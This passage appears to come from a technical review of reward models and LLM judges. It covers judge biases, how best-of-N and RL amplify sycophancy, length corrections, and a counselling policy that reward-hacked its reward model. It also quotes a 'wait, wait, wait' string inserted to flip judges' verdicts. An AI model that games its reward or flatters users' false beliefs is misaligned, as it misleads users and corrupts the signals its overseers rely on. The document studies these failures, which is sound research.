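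Writing criteria before scoring helps, since average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without that step. The quality of the criteria also matters. In an early test on difficult chat comparisons, a standard Gemma model was right 59.1% of the time with no criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 68.0% with GPT-4o criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers needed the correct answers to select those criteria.

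Training has two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model writes three judgments of each example. The researchers discard the wrong judgments, along with any example the larger model judged correctly all three times, and train the new model to imitate the remaining judgments. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the new model receives a reward of 1 when it gives the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

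This reward depends only on the verdict, so reasoning does not protect the model from a bias in its training labels. If annotators preferred a long wrong answer, the model receives 1 for praising the answer's thoroughness and ranking it first, and −1 for finding the mistake and ranking it last.

When scoring new responses, DeepSeek-GRM can repeat the whole process up to 32 times, with the responses in a new random order each time, and add up the scores. If two responses score 7 and 7 in one run, 8 and 6 in the next, and 6 and 7 in the last, the first wins by 21 to 20. DeepSeek-GRM can also use a separate "meta" reward model, which predicts whether a judgment is correct, to discard the less reliable half of the runs before adding the scores.

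Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sampled run to 70.6% with eight, but only to 71.0% with 32. Using the meta reward model raised the 32-run accuracy to 72.8%.

### What voting can correct

If a judge is right with probability p on a given comparison, the majority of five independent verdicts is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

At p = 0.6 this is 68%, and at p = 0.4 it is 32%. Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

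A judge's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of comparisons but only 20% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is longer, so its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of five judgments raises accuracy to 94% on the first group and lowers it to 6% on the second, for an average of 65%. More votes can never raise the average above 67%, and they make the judge almost certain to choose the longer, wrong answer in the second group.

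DeepSeek-GRM's results on questions with checkable answers show that voting can add little when the judge lacks the necessary information. Accuracy was 59.8% with one run and 60.4% with voting over 32. Giving the model the correct answer for reference raised accuracy to 91.6%. On one set of coding problems, the model did no better than guessing, scoring 50.1% with one run and 49.9% with 32.

The same team trained an ordinary scalar reward model on the same base model, and it scored 66.7% on the checkable questions and 68.8% on the coding problems. Writing a critique of a program evidently doesn't establish whether the program works. But DeepSeek-GRM did far better than the scalar model on comparisons about harmlessness.

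### The same judge with and without reasoning

The Qwen3 language models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, which allows a direct test of reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes on RewardBench and also tried other ways to improve the judge without thinking. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

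| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Several votes | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| Written rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | about 1.3 |
| Reference answer from another model | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Thinking | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Thinking improved accuracy much more than voting did and used less compute. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was right on 46.6% of the hard chat comparisons. Voting lowered this to 45.6%, while thinking raised it to 60.1%. The formula predicts that voting will lower accuracy that starts below 50%, but this drop may be chance, since the smallest model also started below 50% and gained 1.5 points from voting.

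A rubric is a written list of what to reward and penalise. Rubrics worked best on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't infer through more reasoning. The safety rubrics define a proper refusal and penalise refusals of harmless requests. Because the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, the gain may partly reflect how well the rubrics match that benchmark's standards. A rubric also has to suit the judge's ability, since the same approach lowered the smallest model's accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%.

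Jayarao and colleagues also tested for bias by measuring how often the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change:

| Change | Direct verdict | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Make the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name the supposed author, such as "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
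| State a response's demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an unrelated sentence about one response | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Length remained the largest problem even with thinking. Thinking helped least when an author was named, which is a simple test of deference to authority. On the hard chat comparisons, it made the judge slightly more sensitive to the author's name, and consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

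A judge that always chooses the wrong answer is perfectly consistent, so consistency does not establish accuracy. Thinking also made verdicts more consistent when the added sentence was about volunteering at an animal shelter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer verdicts in general, which any change is less likely to overturn, rather than from recognising a particular bias.

### JudgeBiasBench

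*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests generative judges for 12 biases and scalar reward models for nine of them. The benchmark starts from pairs of responses with human preference labels. To test whether a judge favors a confident tone, for example, the researchers use a language model to make the better response sound less confident and the worse one more confident. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks most types of edited pair, and the researchers keep the pairs where its choice still matches the human label.

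The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Lower is better.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Confident tone | Sycophancy | Position | All tested biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
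| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (scalar) | 15.5% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 13.7% | – | 11.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps generative judges resist bias. Their table supports this only weakly, because the judges also differ in size and training. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not count among the reasoning models, nearly matches o4-mini overall and is much less sensitive to length. The scalar Skywork model, which generates no text, does about as well as the reasoning judges. Position is the only bias in the table on which all three reasoning models clearly beat Kimi.

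The measure also counts verdicts that change for reasons other than bias. After the edits, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became correct, which is a much clearer sign of bias. The Gemini check may account for some of the improved verdicts, since it removes edited pairs that a strong judge gets wrong. The check may also favour judges that reason like Gemini.

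A more controlled comparison comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on examples designed to counteract these biases. One version first learned to give verdicts directly, and others first learned to imitate another model's reasoning. After all of them went through the same reinforcement learning, the direct version changed 14.3% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, while the others changed between 10.8% and 14.1%, depending on which model's reasoning they had imitated.

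The training examples made a larger difference. With reasoning, the figure was 20.7% without the special examples and 10.8% with them. A scalar reward model built on the same Qwen model improved from 30.4% to 12.2% when the researchers added such examples to its training, so most of the improvement did not require the model to write out its reasoning. But the examples covered the same types of bias as the benchmark, so these results provide little evidence about other types.

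### When the reasoning supports a biased verdict

Reasoning can also lead a judge from a correct verdict to a wrong one. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added statements that gave wrong answers false authority. On a chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the correct answer but changed its verdict because of a citation containing misinformation. The reasoning models were swayed by false authority more on factual questions than on matters of preference, apparently because they relied on it when uncertain about the facts.

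This is a serious limitation on using reasoning to correct bias. Resistance to an authoritative tone matters most when the judge can't easily check the answer, and in those cases reasoning may lead it to give the citation more weight.

Text that only looks like reasoning can influence a judge too. In one JudgeBiasBench test, the researchers put "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the better response and the worse one, so that the worse one looked like a correction. This reversed 11.9% of Claude's correct verdicts, 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's, and 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's.

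The analysis may also follow from the verdict instead of leading to it. While preparing DeepSeek-GRM's training data, the researchers sometimes told the model which response was best before it wrote its critique. These critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A bias toward length could have the same effect if the model settles on the longer answer early and then writes reasons for choosing it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning reduces sycophancy in models that answer questions, but also masks it. A persuasive explanation is therefore poor evidence that a verdict is unbiased. Changing the suspect attribute and scoring the responses again is a better test.

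### Judges that report how many people would agree

A judge can also estimate what share of people would prefer each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this, with or without written reasoning. In their most successful method, each training example has one vote, y, which is 1 if the voter preferred response B and 0 otherwise. The judge reports a probability p that B is preferred and earns

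reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Li and colleagues prove that a judge earns the highest average reward by reporting the true share of voters who prefer B. If that share is 70%, a judge that reports 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that reports 1.0 earns 0.70. The judge can therefore learn the share even if it never sees more than one vote on the same pair.

Before training, asking the judges to reason made them less sensitive to response order. The share of verdicts that stayed the same after the responses were swapped rose from 73% to 81% for Gemma-2-9B and from 50% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training with the reward above raised the share to about 90% for both models. The training data included every pair in both orders, which may explain much of this gain. When Gemma was instead trained to imitate example answers, adding reasoning lowered its consistency from 84% to 78%.

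Sampling many verdicts and counting the votes was a poor way to estimate the share of people who prefer a response. With 30 verdicts from the untrained Gemma judge, the mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.107 when the judge reasoned once and stated a probability. Repeated verdicts from one model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may not match how much people disagree.

Temperature scaling, an inference-time correction that needs much less compute than training, came close to the trained Gemma judge's error. It divides the judge's internal scores for "A" and "B" by a single number, chosen using held-out labels, which makes overconfident probabilities less extreme. This reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.084, compared with 0.076 for the trained judge. But temperature scaling cannot change which response the judge prefers, so the position bias remained and consistency after swapping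 the responses stayed at 80%.

In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, cast the training votes while playing randomly chosen personas. It also supplied the votes for the main test. The judges therefore learned how often Gemini, in those roles, would choose each response. Li and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had labelled. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the experts' majority choice 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but this test did not check whether the judge's reported shares matched the split in human votes.

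The difference could matter for sycophancy. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the language-model judges favoured sycophantic responses far more often than people did. If Gemini 2.5 Flash does too, a judge that matched Gemini's preferences exactly would look perfectly calibrated in the main test but overstate how many people prefer sycophantic responses.

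## What happens when corrected rewards are optimised

Using a corrected reward model's scores to select responses or train a policy can turn a small remaining bias into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how large the bias becomes for sycophancy, which the paper defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. The formulas hold for any attribute of a response.

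### How optimisation amplifies a bias

For best-of-N, let U be the share of the policy's ordinary responses to a prompt that score no higher than a given response. U is 0.5 for the median response and 1 for the best. A response wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N candidates can be the winner. Best-of-N therefore returns a response N × U^(N−1) times as often as the policy alone would. With N = 16, the top response comes back 16 times as often and the median one only 0.0005 times as often. Averaging over all responses gives the effect on an attribute:

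change in the attribute's rate = N × Cov(attribute, U^(N−1))

The covariance, Cov, is positive when responses with the attribute tend to rank high.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's responses are sycophantic and that all of them outrank the rest. Best-of-N avoids sycophancy only if none of the N candidates is sycophantic, so it returns a sycophantic response with probability 1 − 0.8^N. This is 59% for best-of-4 and 97% for best-of-16.

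The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the reward itself instead of the rank:

change in the attribute's rate = Cov(attribute, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

As before, a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model. If sycophantic responses score 1.0 higher than the others and β is 0.5, training raises their share of responses from 20% to 65%.

The same correction can therefore work well in training and do nothing in best-of-N. The table assumes that the responses differ only in sycophancy and that ties are broken at random.

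| Reward for sycophancy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 (original) | 59% | 97% | 65% |
| +0.5 (half corrected) | 59% | 97% | 40% |
| 0 (fully corrected) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.5 (overcorrected) | 0.2% | 0% | 8% |

If responses differ only in the biased feature, halving the bias leaves every ranking unchanged, so best-of-N selects the same responses. A small overcorrection reverses every ranking and almost eliminates agreement. Real responses also differ in other ways that affect their scores, so these changes are less abrupt.

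Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little effect if the reference model almost never agrees with a false belief. A starting rate of 1% would rise to only 7% in the example. The odds of a sycophantic response still grow 7.4-fold, which could matter for a widely used chatbot.

Comparing average rewards can also wrongly predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose 4% of responses are excellent corrections that score 5, 20% are sycophantic and score 1, and 76% are ordinary corrections that score 0. Sycophantic responses average 1, while corrections average 0.25. Best-of-8 returns a sycophantic response 61% of the time, but best-of-64 does so only 7% of the time because it usually finds an excellent correction. If the top-scoring 4% were instead unusually flattering responses, best-of-4 would return one 15% of the time and best-of-64 93% of the time,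 so a test with few candidates would badly underestimate the problem.

### From annotators' votes to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's bias toward agreement to the annotators. They consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds of the share of votes for the agreeing response, so 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes 0.41. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes and the reward model learns them perfectly, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting responses (Theorem 4).

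The ambiguity between bias and quality in Ferrara and colleagues' work is less of an obstacle here because the user's belief is known to be false. Any preference for agreeing with it is a bias by that standard.

A majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are mild and get 60% of the votes against any correction, while the other 10% endorse something outrageous and get 1%. Agreeing responses get 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get a higher reward on average. Weak training would slightly reduce sycophancy. Best-of-N would still increase it, because the mild agreeing responses outrank every correction. If 20% of the policy's responses agree with the user, best-of-16 returns an agreeing response 96% of the time.

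Real votes may not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that even then, the reward favours agreement if the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the reward model's errors (Theorem 5). If all vote shares lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, which corresponds to a vote share of about 56%.

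Annotators might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses, though the paper does not test this.

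### A penalty on agreement

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinarily trained one, as measured by KL, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model did. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy, and that training produces it when

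λ = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses / average of e^(r/β) over correcting responses)

or when λ is zero, if this formula gives a negative number.

In the example with a one-point gap, λ is exactly 1.0. The formula is more informative when scores vary within a group. Suppose agreeing responses score 0 or 2 equally often and correcting responses always score 1. The averages are equal, so a correction that compared averages would change nothing. But training would still favour the agreeing responses that score 2, and preventing this takes a penalty of 0.66 at β = 0.5 or 0.43 at β = 1. The right correction to a reward model therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise it.

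The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it avoids a problem with Fein and colleagues' sycophancy edit, which also made reward models less likely to accept correct suggestions. But it requires ways to recognise both false beliefs and agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language model, a trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations. They warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Recognising false beliefs may be harder, since a developer who could do it reliably on any topic would already have much of what an accurate reward model needs.

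The penalty is also meant only to stop sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the reference model remains. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation. Using a single λ for all prompts takes less, but it controls only the average, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts while it fell on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It is an open question whether the calculated penalty preserves more of the policy's other abilities than a cruder one.

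### How often the reward favours a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on factual questions in which the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

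The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. This difference in average reward predicted how sycophancy changed when the researchers applied best-of-N to a different policy's responses. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

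Optimisation made the policy more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, and an average over all the questions could hide this. A developer could check a correction by counting the prompts for which the corrected reward still favours agreement.

The measured gap may include a preference for style. The instruction to support the user forbids any hint that the user could be wrong, so the agreeing responses may sound more encouraging or more certain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

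The researchers also compared a public language model with a version of it trained by PPO, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test, because PPO training can change a policy in many ways.

### Best-of-64 after a length correction

Fein and colleagues tested whether their length projection improves the responses that best-of-N selects. They used each of the five reward models from their audit, before and after the correction, to select from 64 responses to each prompt. The prompts were 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses, and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K.

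For AlpacaEval, the table gives the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's choices against the original model's. This is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the responses had the same length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Length correlation, AlpacaEval | After correction | Win rate of corrected choices | GSM8K accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
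| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 65.7% |

On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The three Skywork models' win rates rose by less than two points. For AllenAI's model, the correlation almost disappeared, but the choices became clearly worse.

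One possible reason is that the projection also removed some of the quality signal, because the researchers found the length direction for this test by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of the 64 responses to each prompt, instead of two versions of the same correct answer.

Average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the only model with a substantial length correlation on these problems (+0.297). Accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points, or about two problems. Even after the correction, DeBERTa chose a right answer half as often as the best of the newer models.

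The same test shows that a correction fitted to all prompts together can make selection worse. Huang and colleagues' regression reduced the correlation between length and reward across all AlpacaEval responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt, where best-of-N selects, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, the regression raised the within-prompt correlation for AllenAI's model from 0.03 to 0.15 and lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Because GSM8K questions have known answers, such a large loss is good evidence of overcorrection.

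### Training on corrected labels

Shinoda and colleagues used corrected reward models to label preference pairs and then trained two language models on the pairs with DPO. They compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo itself as the judge. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on labels from FsfairX:

| Correction to FsfairX | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
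|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Neuron replacement | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |
| Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |

Neuron replacement improved the length-controlled win rate by 1.7 points and the raw win rate by 1.5. Both gains are small, given that the standard error of a single win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can be as large as 1.8 points, although using the same prompts for every policy makes comparisons somewhat more precise. The answers stayed almost as long as before, which suggests the correction removed little of the length bias.

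The length penalty and the regression shortened answers by about a fifth. Both methods raised the length-controlled win rate by 5 to 6 points but lowered the raw win rate by nearly 3. Shinoda and colleagues take the losses as a sign that these methods penalise long answers too much. But if GPT-4 Turbo favours length for its own sake, it would mark down shorter answers even when they omit nothing of value. The two win rates rest on different assumptions about how much length should count, so the comparison can't settle which correction is best.

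The pattern also varied with the models. When GRM labelled the data for Llama, the regression improved the length-controlled win rate by 2.2 points without lowering the raw win rate. When GRM labelled the data for Gemma-2-9B, neuron replacement lowered the raw win rate by 0.6 points. It also lowered the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, from 8.01 to 7.89. Neuron replacement therefore has trade-offs too, though they are usually smaller.

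Benchmark accuracy did not predict which labels would train the best policy. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was right on 96.6% of RewardBench comparisons, against 86.7% for FsfairX. But Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, lower than when trained on FsfairX's labels corrected with a length penalty. The regression did not change FsfairX's overall accuracy on RM-Bench, yet it produced one of the largest gains in length-controlled win rate.

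### Verbosity, sycophancy and the judge's own bias

Liu and colleagues tested their combined edits with best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They used the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B to select responses from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and to train both models with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues report that the edited rewards reduced verbosity and sycophancy with both methods, while quality stayed about the same.

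Measuring quality and two unwanted attributes after training is closer to what Lamparth and colleagues recommend than a benchmark score is. But the experiment used a reward model that was favourable to the edits. Of the five models that Liu and colleagues edited, RM-Mistral-7B had the lowest original accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict (20%) and gained the most (36 points). A less biased model would have less to correct. Quality also stayed stable, which suggests that users may get shorter and less flattering answers, but not more accurate ones.

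A language model judged almost all of these outcomes, and its biases can hide an improvement or create a false one. Suppose a correction makes a policy's answers better by 0.3 on the reward scale but shorter, and the judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer answer. An accurate judge would prefer the new answers 57% of the time, but this judge prefers them only 45% of the time. A judge that favoured shorter answers would make the same correction look better than it is.

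Ratings of sycophancy are especially open to doubt, because the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic responses much more often than people did. Asking directly whether a response is sycophantic, as Liu and colleagues did, may avoid some of this bias. Fein and colleagues' mathematics test avoids it altogether, because each answer is right or wrong. On that test, the correction helped only the one reward model with a strong length bias.

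### A retrained reward model that failed again

Even a successful correction may not last, because a policy can learn to exploit another weakness in the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this when they trained a language model to act as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

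The reward kept rising over 200 training steps. The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and many replies asked several questions at once. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

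Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 in its original training data. In each new pair, the rejected reply had at least one of the faults they had found, while the preferred reply had none and scored well with the original reward model. After retraining, accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

During policy training with the new reward model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The faults were mostly different this time, apparently because the retraining had removed some of the old exploits and the policy had learned new ones.

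The appearance of new exploits after retraining is a serious problem for any correction based on a fixed list of attributes. If retraining on thousands of examples did not prevent them, editing a few directions in the hidden state probably wouldn't either, although Baldo and colleagues did not test this. Their result comes from a single retrained model in one domain. The way they chose the new pairs may also have contributed to the exploits, since every preferred reply had to score well with the original reward model, which could have reinforced biases they had not yet found.

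### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, updates the correction while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their rewards. It looks for faults that are common among the high-scoring responses and writes a description of any new one. A smaller language model then checks every response for the faults on the list, and the training reward becomes

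reward − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in the response)

The list gains at most one fault at a time, and the program removes a fault when it no longer appears in the responses. The reward model does not change.

| Task and measure | Reward model alone: best | Reward model alone: final | With penalties: best | With penalties: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
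| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised both the best and the final scores, but both policies still finished somewhat below their best. Dynalize also raised the MindEval score when the researchers used it with the retrained reward model, and when they trained the policy on multi-turn conversations instead of single replies.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also rated the results, so its ratings might have favoured responses that avoided what it had penalised. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. The policy trained with penalties led by 0.46 and 0.64 points near the end of training, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although all three could mark down the same habits.

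The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on the part of MindEval that rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases, which is close to what many of the penalties target. The other four parts, including clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, which suggests that the policy improved in more than style.

Dynalize doesn't require anyone to name the biases in advance, which is an advantage over the corrections tested on benchmarks. But it relies on GLM 5.2 to judge what counts as a fault, and that judgement could be wrong. Some penalties concern obvious filler, but others discourage the counsellor from explaining why an exercise works, which some patients might want to know. The instructions tell GLM 5.2 not to list the same fault twice, yet five of the 20 counselling penalties describe unrequested explanations in slightly different words. If all five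 were active at once, a single explanation could lower the reward by 2.5 points, which would be an overcorrection given that the average reward near the end of training was about 1.

The method also reacts to a fault only after it has appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as fast as before until the list included a penalty that covered it. A fault that appears in nearly every response may be even harder to catch, because GLM 5.2 looks for differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses.

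### Choosing less aggressively

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and rely on it less, for example by sampling fewer candidates, raising β, stopping training early, or choosing at random among several high-scoring responses instead of always taking the top-scoring one.

In the example where 20% of responses are sycophantic and outrank all the others, choosing at random from the top half of a large set of candidates returns a sycophantic response 40% of the time. With best-of-N, the rate approaches 100% as the set grows. Another rule chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(r/β). With many candidates, this approximates the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally produce, so with a one-point bonus for sycophancy and β = 1, the rate also approaches about 40%.

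Both rules limit the harm from a bias that nobody has identified, which a targeted correction can't do. But they limit the benefit of an accurate reward just as much. If the top 20% of responses deserved their scores, best-of-16 would return one of them 97% of the time, while these rules would do so only about 40% of the time. Neither rule makes a sycophantic response less likely than it was before selection, because the reward still ranks it first.

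Baldo and colleagues' results suggest that early stopping can achieve a large share of the benefit of penalties without using them, and it also saves computation. In the counselling experiment, the policy trained on the reward model alone averaged 3.39 late in training, and the one with penalties averaged 3.84. Stopping the first policy at its best point would have given 3.69, about two thirds of the way to the second. In creative writing, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 60% of the difference.

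To stop at the right point, however, the developer needs to know when quality starts to fall, and the reward can't show this because it keeps rising. The researchers could find the peak because they had a separate benchmark. The developer faces the same problem when choosing N or β. In the example with a few unusually flattering responses, sycophancy looks tolerable at N = 4 and is almost universal at N = 64, and only a measure other than the reward would reveal the change.

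### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In a public account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said this happened because it gave too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

This explanation fits the theory. Suppose a developer adds two reward signals together, one that scores sycophantic responses 0.8 lower than others and one that scores them 1.0 higher. If the second signal counts for half as much as the first, sycophantic responses score 0.3 lower overall, and training reduces them. If both count equally, they score 0.2 higher, and training makes them more common. Changing the relative weight reverses the effect even though neither signal has become more biased. These numbers are illustrative because the actual rewards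 are not public.

The GPT-4o case shows that a sycophantic policy can pass through a leading developer's training and testing and reach the public. Outside researchers can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the reward, because they can't compare GPT-4o with a version that differs only in the weight of those signals. OpenAI's explanation, which is an account of its own mistake, does not establish whether the annotators, the base model or an accidental pattern in the data caused the preference for agreement, or whether an inference-time correction would have prevented it.
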